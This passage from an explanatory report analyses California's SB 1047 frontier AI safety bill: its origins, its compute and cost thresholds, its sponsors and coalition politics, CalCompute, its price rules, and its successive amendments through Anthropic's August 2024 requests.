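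The bill's whistleblower protection cites its source, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report suspected violations of law. On its own, that section would have done little for AI safety, because it was not ordinarily illegal for a developer to ignore its own safety plan. The drafters made this a violation and applied the existing protection to employees who reported it to the Attorney General. They also required developers to tell employees about these rights.

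In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked regulators to require whistleblower protections and incident reporting, so these ideas were already circulating among scientists who later endorsed the bill. The price-transparency rules and CalCompute had other origins and were more closely associated with Economic Security California Action.

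### What the drafters left out

The bill was milder than some of what CAIS had published. In a 2023 paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argued that companies should be legally liable for what their AI systems do, and gave strict liability as one option. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

SB 1047 would have judged developers by their conduct. The Division would have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a covered model, and one factor was whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar companies. That comparison concerns fault, which would not matter under strict liability. SB 294 had taken a similar approach, with its "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks".

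SB 1047 also did not include licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework included one. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. SB 1047 required certifications and plans, but developers did not have to wait for the Division to approve them. Calvin said he, too, doubted that governments had the expertise to run a centralized regulator.

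The bill also left testing to developers, who would report the results, rather than to the government. This suited a state with few specialists of its own. But the state would have to depend heavily on evidence from the companies it was supposed to oversee, as the Future of Life Institute's complaint about homework suggests.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. SB 1047 didn't include such a pause either, though its ban on training a model that posed an unreasonable risk could have stopped a particular project. Calvin thought many opponents were reacting less to the bill than to what might follow it, because they saw it as a first step toward shutting down AI development.

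He called the bill "pretty remarkably modest and deferential to companies" and said that many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability or government testing. Comparing the bill with CAIS's earlier work supports his view on liability, but gives it less support on the positive safety determination, because the drafters included an idea that CAIS's researchers had published the year before.

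### Whether computing power measures danger

Wiener defended the threshold to the Judiciary Committee by arguing that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations. Tests suggested that they had no hazardous capabilities yet but showed warning signs, so Wiener considered it prudent to start checking models once their training used more than ten times that many operations.

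The first part of this argument rests on what researchers call scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the computing power C used in training grows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

A tenfold increase, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. The formula is a reason to test larger models, but it doesn't predict what the tests will find, such as whether the improved model could help someone make a weapon.

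Opponents criticized the threshold on several grounds. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said the threshold "will become obsolete within a year" and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Ball said he had never seen a scientific basis for 10^26. He thought people would have said that each new generation of models might be dangerous, including GPT-4 when GPT-3 was the best available.

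Calvin accepted the comparison but said companies were right to test GPT-4 before releasing it, even though it turned out not to have these capabilities. This is a good argument for testing, which costs little compared with training. It is less persuasive for the heavier duties that applied when a developer could not make the determination in advance, because those duties began before there were any test results.

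The drafters had tried to deal with obsolescence. A model also counted as covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every year. By 2027, a developer could match the 2024 standard with

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

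and the bill would cover its model despite the lower count. But this made the bill's reach less certain. Judiciary staff wanted to know who would decide which performance tests counted, and a developer would have to predict its model's scores before training. Calvin said that a company surprised by how good its model was would not be in trouble, as long as it then put the safeguards in place.

The bill used both a fixed number, which is easy to apply but goes out of date, and a performance test, which keeps up with the technology but leaves developers unsure whether the law applies to them. It drew complaints about both weaknesses. SB 294 had avoided the problem by leaving the term undefined, as the law firm Akin pointed out in *California Senate Bill 294*.

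Ball had another objection to compute thresholds. When a law applies only to firms above a certain size, some firms stay small to avoid it, but most still want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, want to use less computing power, so he expected regulators to keep lowering the threshold to keep covering them. He also thought training costs would fall until the bill applied to far more than a few giant companies.

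In May 2024, training costs still supported the sponsors' position. Nathan Labenz, the host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, cited an estimate of 4 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which was still in training. He put the computing cost at about $200 million at retail prices. At that rate, 10^26 operations would have cost about $500 million. The later $100 million test addressed much of Ball's concern about falling costs.

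### Whether a developer could show that a model was safe

The industry coalition called the positive safety determination a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to train a model to learn whether it was dangerous, but had to determine that it wasn't dangerous before training it. Judiciary staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, and the bill's text supports them. A developer had to decide before training whether it could make the determination, and if it couldn't, it could still go ahead with precautions. Staff expected most developers to take that route.

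A better version of the objection is that almost nobody could have made the determination for a new and more capable model. Testing can show that a model has a capability, but if testers don't find one, they may just not have tried the right approach. The developer also had to allow for other people removing the model's safeguards or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

Labenz cited research by the nonprofit FAR AI that found a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, even when the person fine-tuning it didn't intend to. A developer therefore couldn't rely on those refusals as proof of safety. This mattered most for companies that release a model's weights, because they can't stop anyone from changing the copies.

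The February text also included an easier way to qualify. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant performance tests than a model that had already qualified, or than a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This helped companies that were catching up with existing models, but not a developer at the frontier, whose model was meant to score higher than any before it.

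The determination was therefore mostly an exemption for less capable models, and the sponsors could reasonably say this was its purpose. But claiming the exemption was risky, because a determination counted as unreasonable if it overlooked a danger that a comparable developer or a recognized testing body had identified by the time of release, even if the company didn't know about it.

The trade association Chamber of Progress said the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction" about imaginary threats. Judiciary staff responded by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the AI companies. Those warnings show that the concern was widespread among experts, but not that developers could measure the danger reliably, which the determination required them to do.

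### Regulating models before standards exist

Ball's broadest objection was that the bill regulated AI itself rather than its uses, which he compared to "regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing, and that governments usually regulate how people use such technologies. He preferred controls closer to the harm and praised new federal rules requiring some researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

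Calvin liked the DNA rules too, and he agreed that regulating uses is often right. But he pointed out that governments place duties on people who handle nuclear material, in addition to trying to catch terrorists who use plutonium. Ball replied that people don't have plutonium on their phones. The disagreement depends partly on whether controls at later stages can stop an attack. Screening DNA orders may block one route to a biological weapon, but a cyberattack carried out entirely with software has no equivalent checkpoint.

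Ball also thought the bill put things in the wrong order. He wanted scientists to study AI systems and turn what they learned into standards, which legislators could then refer to in laws. Without standards, he said, companies had to work out what to do themselves and could face a lawsuit if the state disagreed. Calvin said he would love to spend five years on the standards first, but that severe attacks might happen in the meantime. Ball expected society to adapt as the dangers appeared, but Calvin doubted it could do so fast enough.

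The industry coalition made a related argument, that California should wait for NIST and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute to finish their work. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, raised the conflict with federal efforts less than two weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The drafters had partly anticipated this objection, because the bill would have automatically added new NIST guidance to a developer's duties. But NIST generally writes its guidance as voluntary advice from which organizations can choose what suits them. An instruction to "implement all" of it would have left developers unsure which suggestions were legally binding.

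## Why Encode Justice and Economic Security California joined

CAIS was warning about AI catastrophe before SB 1047 existed, but the bill's other two sponsors started out working on other issues. Encode Justice grew out of a dispute over bail, and Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

### From bail algorithms to frontier models

Sneha Revanur was a high school student in San Jose in 2020 when she came across Senate Bill 10, a California law to replace cash bail with pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face another arrest. The law was on hold because bail bond lobbyists had forced a referendum on it, as Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* recounts. Revanur also wanted the law to fail, but she objected to the software, while the lobbyists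 were defending their business.

Sneha Revanur launched Encode Justice in July 2020, according to the group's biography of her, *Sneha Revanur*. That November, 56% of voters rejected a law that would have mandated pretrial risk assessments, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The bail industry also worked to defeat the law, so the vote doesn't show how much the four-month-old student group achieved.

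On her website, Revanur described Encode as confronting "bias, discrimination, and surveillance" from systems such as facial recognition and pretrial tools. Little is public about who funded this work, but InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* names the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, as an initial funder. By 2024, when Revanur was 19, the White House had invited her to a discussion of AI with Vice President Harris.

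SB 1047 would not have addressed the problem that led her to found the group. A pretrial tool typically scores a defendant on a handful of factors, and building one takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The bill's list of critical harms also did not include discrimination.

Revanur's argument for the bill was mainly about who gets to decide. She told the Assembly privacy committee on 18 June that companies were racing to release powerful models while the public bore the risks and had no say, and that her generation would inherit the results. She said history showed that industries can't be trusted to regulate themselves when safety costs them money, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The same argument works against a bail algorithm, and people can accept it without thinking catastrophe is likely.

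Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, also compared AI with social media. In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (2024), he argued that governments had let social media grow without rules, and that the results included mental health crises and a loss of privacy. He warned that AI could disproportionately harm vulnerable groups and young people. This warning came closest to connecting Encode's old concerns with its new ones, but he didn't explain why it would apply to the disasters in the bill. A power grid failure would affect almost everyone, though people with less money usually find it harder to cope.

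Encode's letter to the California Senate Judiciary Committee sounded more like CAIS. In the passage that staff quoted, the group discussed testing, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous uses and monitoring after release, but didn't mention bias.

Encode did a good deal of work for the campaign. Revanur testified in April and June. Gandhi lobbied legislators alongside Thomas Woodside of the CAIS Action Fund, and he wrote an open reply when Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats came out against the bill. It is less clear what the group got in return. Revanur said in February that it was "incredible to see youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but nobody has named a clause that Encode wrote. Its main gain was probably being a sponsor of such a prominent bill. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained at the June hearing that SB 1047 was all members had heard about for six months.

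### An economic group's case for an AI bill

Economic Security California Action is an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national advocacy group. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start the wider organization in 2016. It became known for promoting guaranteed income and helped fund a trial in Stockton, California, that gave residents $500 a month. It later also funded work against monopolies, which is more closely related to its interest in AI.

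Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California, first presented SB 1047 as a bill about public computing. Her group's announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), opened with CalCompute and covered safety testing later. Olle said people with good ideas in science or medicine couldn't pursue them because they lacked the computing power and money needed to develop AI. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action again put CalCompute first in its statement.

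In its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the group wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI business needs. It added that the three companies also owned businesses that supplied or competed with their customers, so they could offer better deals to companies they favored. Olle based her case for safety rules on the same complaint about corporate power. After the Assembly vote in August, she said in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that a few executives and investors should not decide what was safe for millions of people.

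By then she was giving safety at least as much space as CalCompute. Her group had moved in that direction by June, when Ari Kagan, founder of a startup that made donation software for nonprofits, testified for the group. He spent almost all his two minutes on catastrophic risks, including attacks on the electric grid and another pandemic. Revanur was the one who told the committee about the public computing cluster.

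### What the bill said about CalCompute

The first versions required the state's Department of Technology to create CalCompute, but left most of the design to consultants, including people from national laboratories, public universities and private companies. The consultants had to study the existing cloud market and recommend how large CalCompute should be. They also had to work out how to choose projects, how to judge their possible harm, and whether the cluster would help the state keep its technical staff. The text required a "fully owned and hosted" platform, with experts to run it and train its users.

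| | SB 294 outline, September 2023 | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Left open | Department of Technology, with consultants | A consortium in the Government Operations Agency |
| Purpose | Research into safe and secure large AI systems | The same research, plus "equitable innovation" | AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" |
| Users, as Wiener's office described them | Researchers and smaller developers | Startups, researchers and community groups | Startups, researchers and community groups |
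| Money | Left open | State budget, private donations, grants and local funds | Work to start only if a later budget paid for it |

According to BillSponsor, the final text only required the consortium to produce a framework and report to the legislature by 1 January 2026. Economic Security California Action's largest gain was therefore a plan for a public computing cluster.

Judiciary staff explained the need for CalCompute with figures from the Washington Post. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips needed for AI work, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities three. CalCompute could have helped a group like Stanford's without coming near Meta's scale. It probably could not have trained a covered model, since training one would have cost over $100 million.

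The Future of Life Institute supported CalCompute but worried about its private donations. It wrote that the most likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate, and that a project that depended on their money might come to serve them. It asked Wiener to limit donors' influence and to use public money where possible. Staff shared the concern and suggested stronger transparency rules. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised CalCompute.

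### The price rules

A second set of provisions addressed the favoritism that Economic Security California Action had described. A developer that sold access to a covered model would have to publish a uniform price schedule for each level of quality and quantity, and could not engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or deciding who got access. The same rules would apply to operators of very large computing clusters, except that they could give free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

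Suppose a cloud company charges an AI developer it partly owns $2 an hour for each chip, and charges an independent startup $3 for the same service. For a million chip-hours, the startup pays $1 million more. Under the bill, both would see the same published price for that quantity. The company could apparently still offer lower hourly prices on bigger orders, so the largest buyers would have kept that advantage.

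The ban on discrimination was weaker than it sounds. The word "unlawful" suggests that it covered only conduct other laws already prohibited, and "noncompetitive activity" had no obvious limits. Publishing prices would have been the bigger change, because it would have let a startup see that it was paying more than other customers.

Wiener was still promoting the price rules at the June hearing, where he said they would give startups "a shot" at getting computing power. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, his office and Olle both praised CalCompute, but neither mentioned the price rules.

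### Whether the sponsors made a deal

Scott Alexander gives the best-known account of how these economic provisions ended up in the same bill as safety testing. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that Economic Security came up with CalCompute, and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the AI safety camp's. His sources were anonymous, and his wording suggests that he wasn't sure of the details.

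The dates suggest that Economic Security California did not originate CalCompute. It was already in SB 294, which Senator Scott Wiener announced in September 2023, and by Nathan Calvin's usual account Wiener recruited the sponsors after that. In the announcement, Wiener's office credited the idea to Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud, which would have given academics access to large-scale computing. The announcement did not mention Economic Security California. The group could have been among the unnamed experts whom the office consulted, but it would still have been adapting an idea that Stanford had already published.

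Alexander's story fits the price rules better. Wiener's office didn't mention the rules in September, but they were in the bill by February, after the sponsors had joined, and they matched the complaint about market power in Economic Security's letter. Economic Security may also have influenced the talk of "equitable" innovation and the addition of community groups to CalCompute's users. Nobody has publicly confirmed any of this.

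The sponsors may not have made a trade with each other. Wiener's outline had included both safety rules and public computing from the beginning, so his bill offered each group something it wanted. The sponsors' testimony suggests that they may then have agreed to defend each other's parts, but none of them has described such an agreement.

### What CAIS gained and what it gave up

Opponents could easily dismiss CAIS as part of a small movement. Fortune (2024) brought up CAIS's Open Philanthropy funding and the link to effective altruism. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." That criticism was harder to make against Encode Justice, a youth movement that began by campaigning on bail, or Economic Security California, a progressive group that wanted a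 public computing cluster.

At the June hearing, the committee allowed two supporting witnesses. The other sponsors filled both places, so a 19-year-old and a startup founder made the case for the bill. The CAIS Action Fund's lobbyist gave only her name and the fund's position, and Chris Painter of the testing group METR was there for technical questions.

The bill's support also broadened. In April, Judiciary staff listed 41 supporters, including the sponsors. Many were AI safety groups or technology startups, and the only union was a council of iron workers. By the day of the veto, the sponsors claimed the support of several large unions, including SEIU, which represents service workers, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Their joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), also listed the National Organization for Women, the Latino Community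 Foundation and more than 100 youth leaders. The release doesn't show who recruited these groups, and some may have joined without help from Encode or Economic Security, but CAIS would have had trouble assembling that list alone.

In exchange, CAIS had to support a broader bill and share control of the message. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Wiener called it a "light touch" measure that wrote companies' own promises into law. In the same release from his office, Olle said it was long past time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "unchecked power". Her statement could have made people in the industry who were inclined to believe Wiener doubt him.

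Dean Ball thought the coalition was attracting people who simply disliked AI. The day after the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Encode had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA who knew little about catastrophic risk. He said some of them dismissed the possibility altogether and supported the bill because it would hurt AI. He feared that the safety movement, which he considered broadly pro-technology, would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He wanted the movement to pursue audits, whistleblower protections or transparency in separate, smaller bills.

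Alexander conceded part of this. He read the union's letter to Newsom as coming from actors who were worried about their voices and jobs and would back almost any bill against AI. But he said a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk, and that a few people in show business had cared about the subject for years. By then, the actors also had less need of SB 1047 to protect their own work. That month, Newsom had gone to the union's headquarters to sign two other AI bills that appealed directly to its members, according to The Verge Today. This doesn't refute Ball, who thought the actors' hostility went beyond any particular grievance.

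Alexander replied that the alliance didn't require perfect agreement, because coalition politics never does. He wrote that supporters had already weakened the bill and opponents had ignored the concessions, so Ball should show that anyone would switch sides for a still weaker version. Gandhi had rejected the charge of hostility to technology a month before Ball's article, calling himself a "digital native" who was optimistic about AI.

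Ball's criticism is stronger as a warning about future bills than as an account of SB 1047. The actors campaigned publicly in September, after the legislature had finished with the text, so they could affect only whether Newsom signed. Encode and Economic Security California had backed the bill since February, and after the veto they jointly sponsored SB 53, the 2025 law that revived CalCompute.

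## Amendments from February to July 2024

Senator Scott Wiener and four legislative committees produced eight new versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 3 July 2024. Wiener's own amendments mostly made concessions to industry and open-source developers. The Assembly privacy committee made the bill stricter but also removed two of its heaviest duties.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the dates of the bill's versions. The histories from Plural Policy and the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) show how the spring amendments were made.

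| Version | Who put the changes in | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Wiener | Reworked definition of a covered model |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | New definition of AI; "in 2024" removed from the threshold |
| 16 April | Wiener | Limited duty exemption; narrower guidance |
| 30 April and 16 May | Wiener, then Senate Appropriations Committee | Fewer jobs for the Frontier Model Division |
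| 5 June | Wiener | $100 million test; fine-tuning line; narrower shutdown |
| 20 June | Assembly privacy committee | No exemption; audits; adjustable thresholds; a board |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | New audit, enforcement and whistleblower rules |

### The Senate versions

The California Legislature removed the stray words "in 2024" from the 10^26 test in its 8 April text. Read literally, those words limited the test to models trained in 2024, before the law could take effect. Only the "similar performance" test would have covered later models.

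On 16 April, Wiener amended the bill to make the developer's safety assessment optional. The earlier text stated that a developer "shall determine" whether it could make a positive safety determination. The California Legislature's 16 April text stated that it "may determine" whether its model qualified for a limited duty exemption. In a May letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, an industry coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the definitions of "positive safety determination" and "limited duty exemption" matched. The coalition was nearly right, since a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before. The amendment only let a company that expected to fail the test skip it.

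Wiener also narrowed the definition of the guidance that developers had to follow. Judiciary staff had found the definition vague, and CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, had called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". The old definition included the work of standards bodies and practices recognized by "relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector", wording that could have given CAIS's own recommendations legal force. The new one kept only federal guidance, the Division's guidance and the practices of comparable developers.

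Other changes that day loosened some parts of the bill and tightened others. The wording on lawsuits by the Attorney General changed from "shall commence" to "may bring". But developers now had to take any "other measures that are reasonably necessary" against hazardous capabilities, and the amendments extended the penalty of perjury to their annual certifications.

By this version, the bill included the open-source advisory committee. The Division would appoint the committee to write testing guidelines for open-source models without hazardous capabilities, suggest incentives such as tax credits for open-source models the bill didn't cover, and advise on future policy. Most of this would have helped developers of small or harmless models and done little for a company planning to publish the weights of a covered model.

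While the bill was in Senate Appropriations, the Division lost three duties: hosting confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices, advising the legislature on AI bills, and monitoring AI risks and markets. The reason may be that appropriations committees look for savings.

### Wiener's changes for industry

Two weeks after the Senate passed the bill, Wiener amended it again. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that he wanted to address industry groups' concerns. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups feared liability most, and that many people in AI thought the bill would "effectively kill off open-source AI".

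Ari Kagan, whom Bloomberg Law described as a consultant working with Wiener, told a town hall that enforcement would be "extremely light-touch" because the Attorney General had little capacity. The amendments in the California Legislature's 5 June text gave a firmer assurance than this prediction.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or "similar or greater performance" | Over 10^26 operations, and a computing cost above $100 million |
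| Fine-tuned models | Any modified copy remained a "derivative" of the original | A copy became a separate model once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's computing power |
| Full shutdown | All copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster operator |
| Exemption standard | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has none |
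| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% for repeat violations | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% |

Deleting the "similar performance" test and adding the cost test both narrowed the bill's reach. Startups could now be sure that the bill did not cover a company training a new model for less than $100 million, however well the model performed. This also excluded a developer who matched the largest models with better methods and less computing power. The exemption still depended on benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, although that definition no longer mentioned any.

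The old shutdown clause worried open-source developers because "a person" could mean anyone. A company that published its weights might have needed a way to shut down copies on strangers' computers. Wiener also excluded copies released under standard, non-negotiated licenses, which include most open-source licenses. He later said he made such changes in response to open-source concerns, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). He gave the same reason for the rule that developers aren't responsible for an open model once someone has turned it into what is effectively a different one.

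The Chamber of Commerce's coalition conceded that the amendments "take important steps in responding to the open-source community" but stayed opposed. It found the shutdown exclusions insufficient and hard to interpret.

Two less noticed changes also favored developers. The bill had measured a model's dangers against a world with no covered models. The amended version treated exempt covered models as already available, so a new model wasn't hazardous merely for enabling something those models already made easy. The amendments also barred courts from imposing civil penalties for violations before 2026.

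### What 10^26 operations cost

Because the cost test used the market price of cloud computing, the same training run could fall under the bill in one year and outside it in another. Suppose a chip performs 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 35% of the nominal peak of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024. Then a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2.86 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 79 million chip-hours

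The run costs about $159 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $79 million at $1. The bill covers the model only if the price is above about $1.26 per chip-hour. The chip speed and the prices are illustrative assumptions, and neither the bill nor the committee's analysis gives figures for either.

The result depends heavily on which price a developer uses. Nathan Labenz's retail-price estimate implies a cost of $500 million, or $6.30 per chip-hour on the same assumptions, but large customers often pay much less than retail. The bill called for "average market prices" as "reasonably assessed by the developer", so whether a model near the threshold was covered could be disputed. The bill did stop a company that owned its chips from using its own lower costs.

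The later June text fixed the price of computing at the start of training, so a drop in prices after that could exempt a new model of the same size but not one already trained. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold with inflation from 2026, which would have favored developers further.

Penalties depended on the same price. For the $159 million run, the maximum penalty was $16 million for a first violation and $48 million for a repeat violation.

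### The Assembly privacy committee's changes

On 18 June, Wiener told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he accepted its amendments, including the removal of the limited duty exemption, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee explained most of the amendments in its staff analysis.

| Subject | Text of 5 June | Committee's version | Staff's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
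| Exemption | Available for models without hazardous capabilities | None | Developers had to assess a model that didn't exist yet |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Developers had to "refrain from" it | Developers "shall not" do it | "Refrain" might only mean trying not to |
| Copies | Derivatives escaped most duties, whoever ran them | The developer also answers for derivatives | A developer could have copied its own model to avoid the bill |
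| Harms | Only those much harder to cause without a covered model | All listed harms, except those from publicly accessible information | A robot that stabbed people might not count, since its maker could have used a knife |
| Computing thresholds | Fixed in the bill | The Division could revise them from 2027 | Smaller models might become dangerous, or larger ones prove harmless |

The Chamber had argued again that nobody could judge a model before training it. In April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff had dismissed this complaint as a misreading. The Assembly staff took it more seriously, but they responded by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks. They also thought it made little sense to assume that models above a certain size were risky and then exempt some of them completely.

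The sponsors kept backing the bill without the exemption, though this was the clause closest to CAIS's published research. The safety protocol kept part of the idea, since it still had to give "reasonable assurance" before training that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk.

The analysis also records a rare explanation from the sponsors, who told staff, with Wiener, that the old limit on harms was meant for information a model might provide but people could easily find elsewhere. Staff rewrote the limit accordingly but admitted that the new wording was imperfect, because information online might itself have come from another advanced model.

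The amendments made outside audits mandatory, as the Future of Life Institute had asked and Senate Judiciary staff had suggested. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, so an auditor could have blocked a release by refusing to sign.

The Division's power to revise the compute threshold was limited because the $100 million test still applied. Staff noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, but the Division could not have extended coverage to that level on its own. On the earlier assumptions, $100 million buys about 6.3 × 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour, so lowering the threshold below that would have had no effect. At $1 per chip-hour, it buys 1.26 × 10^26, so any reduction below the original 10^26 would have had no effect.

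The committee put the Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models because the Division would now decide which models the bill covered and who could audit them. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would each appoint one more. This gave the open-source community a vote on the board in addition to its advisory committee.

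The committee's version also eased some requirements on developers. It settled the shutdown dispute by requiring them to be able to stop only training, their own models and the "derivatives controlled by a developer". It removed the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, leaving a duty to take "other reasonable measures" and the ban on use and release. Developers now had only to "consider applicable guidance" instead of having to "implement all covered guidance", so the Division could no longer create binding safety duties by issuing advice. Staff explained the shutdown change at length but said little about the other two.

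### When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

The amendments changed when responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed to the company that modified it. Under Wiener's threshold, the original developer remained responsible until fine-tuning took 25% as much computing power as the original training. The privacy committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, beyond which the company doing the fine-tuning became the developer.

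The new threshold was 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 7.5% for one trained with 4 × 10^26. The original developer of a larger model could therefore hand over responsibility sooner than under the old rule.

The bill had no separate dollar test for fine-tuning. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $48 million, so a company could become a developer by spending that much on modifying an existing model. Staff wrote that the bill affected only models that cost over $100 million to train, which was true of the original model but not of the modification.

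Staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much further training. Their evidence came from leaked specifications for GPT-4, which they treated cautiously, and from OpenAI's advice to customers. The leak put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said a model's behavior began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which staff converted to roughly 200,000 tokens at about 2,048 tokens each. With the number of parameters unchanged, computing power grows in line with tokens, so the 30% line corresponds to

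0.30 × 13 trillion = 3.9 trillion tokens

which is about 20 million times the amount that starts to change behavior.

The comparison shows that the line didn't correspond to changes in behavior, but it doesn't show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous. A hundred examples might only change the style of a model's answers, or they might be enough to remove its refusals, as FAR AI's research suggested. If they were enough, the original developer would have remained responsible for almost anything people did to the model afterwards.

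Lowering the threshold enough to cover customization with 200,000 tokens would have made almost anyone who customized a model its legal developer. If a model trained with 10^26 operations had used 13 trillion tokens, a proportional share of its $159 million training cost for 200,000 tokens would be less than $3. The committee kept the threshold and let the Division revise it starting in 2027, when there might be better evidence.

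Chamber of Progress objected that the lighter requirements for derivative models would push companies to build on existing models instead of training their own, which would entrench the largest developers. The $100 million threshold weakened this argument. A startup training a smaller model from scratch had no duties under the bill, so the incentive would have mattered mainly to companies that could afford to exceed the threshold.

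### The July version

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, and the bill's 3 July text softened the audit rule after two weeks. Developers would still have to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor no longer needed state accreditation and the developer no longer needed a certificate before release. A critical audit could give the Attorney General evidence but would not stop a release. The change also removed the Division's power over auditors, which had been one of the committee's two reasons for creating the board.

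The July text narrowed the definition of critical harm in some places and widened it in others. A cyberattack now counted only if the model had provided "precise instructions" for it. Developers were also not responsible for harm caused by other software if their model had not materially contributed to it. But for models acting on their own, the July text expanded the crimes that counted from serious or violent felonies to any crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would include a large fraud. The exception for public information now required a source "other than a covered model", which addressed the privacy staff's concern about one model repeating another.

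The enforcement and whistleblower sections, which Wiener had promised to revise, grew the most. The amended bill let the state recover its legal costs and barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers. It protected employees, including those of contractors, who reported any AI model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the bill didn't cover the model and their employer had broken no law. The Labor Commissioner could help enforce this protection. Wiener had also agreed to place CalCompute within California's university system, but the July text left it with the Department of Technology.

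## The August 2024 amendments and Anthropic's requests

In July 2024 SB 1047 reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee, its last stop before the Assembly floor. On 23 July Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a letter with 15 requests. Three weeks later the committee passed the bill with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests.

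### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) took a "support if amended" position in the letter. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made every change it proposed. If the legislature made only some of the changes, Anthropic might or might not support the result. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told 80,000 Hours that this made Anthropic formally neutral, and that some people had misread the letter as opposition.

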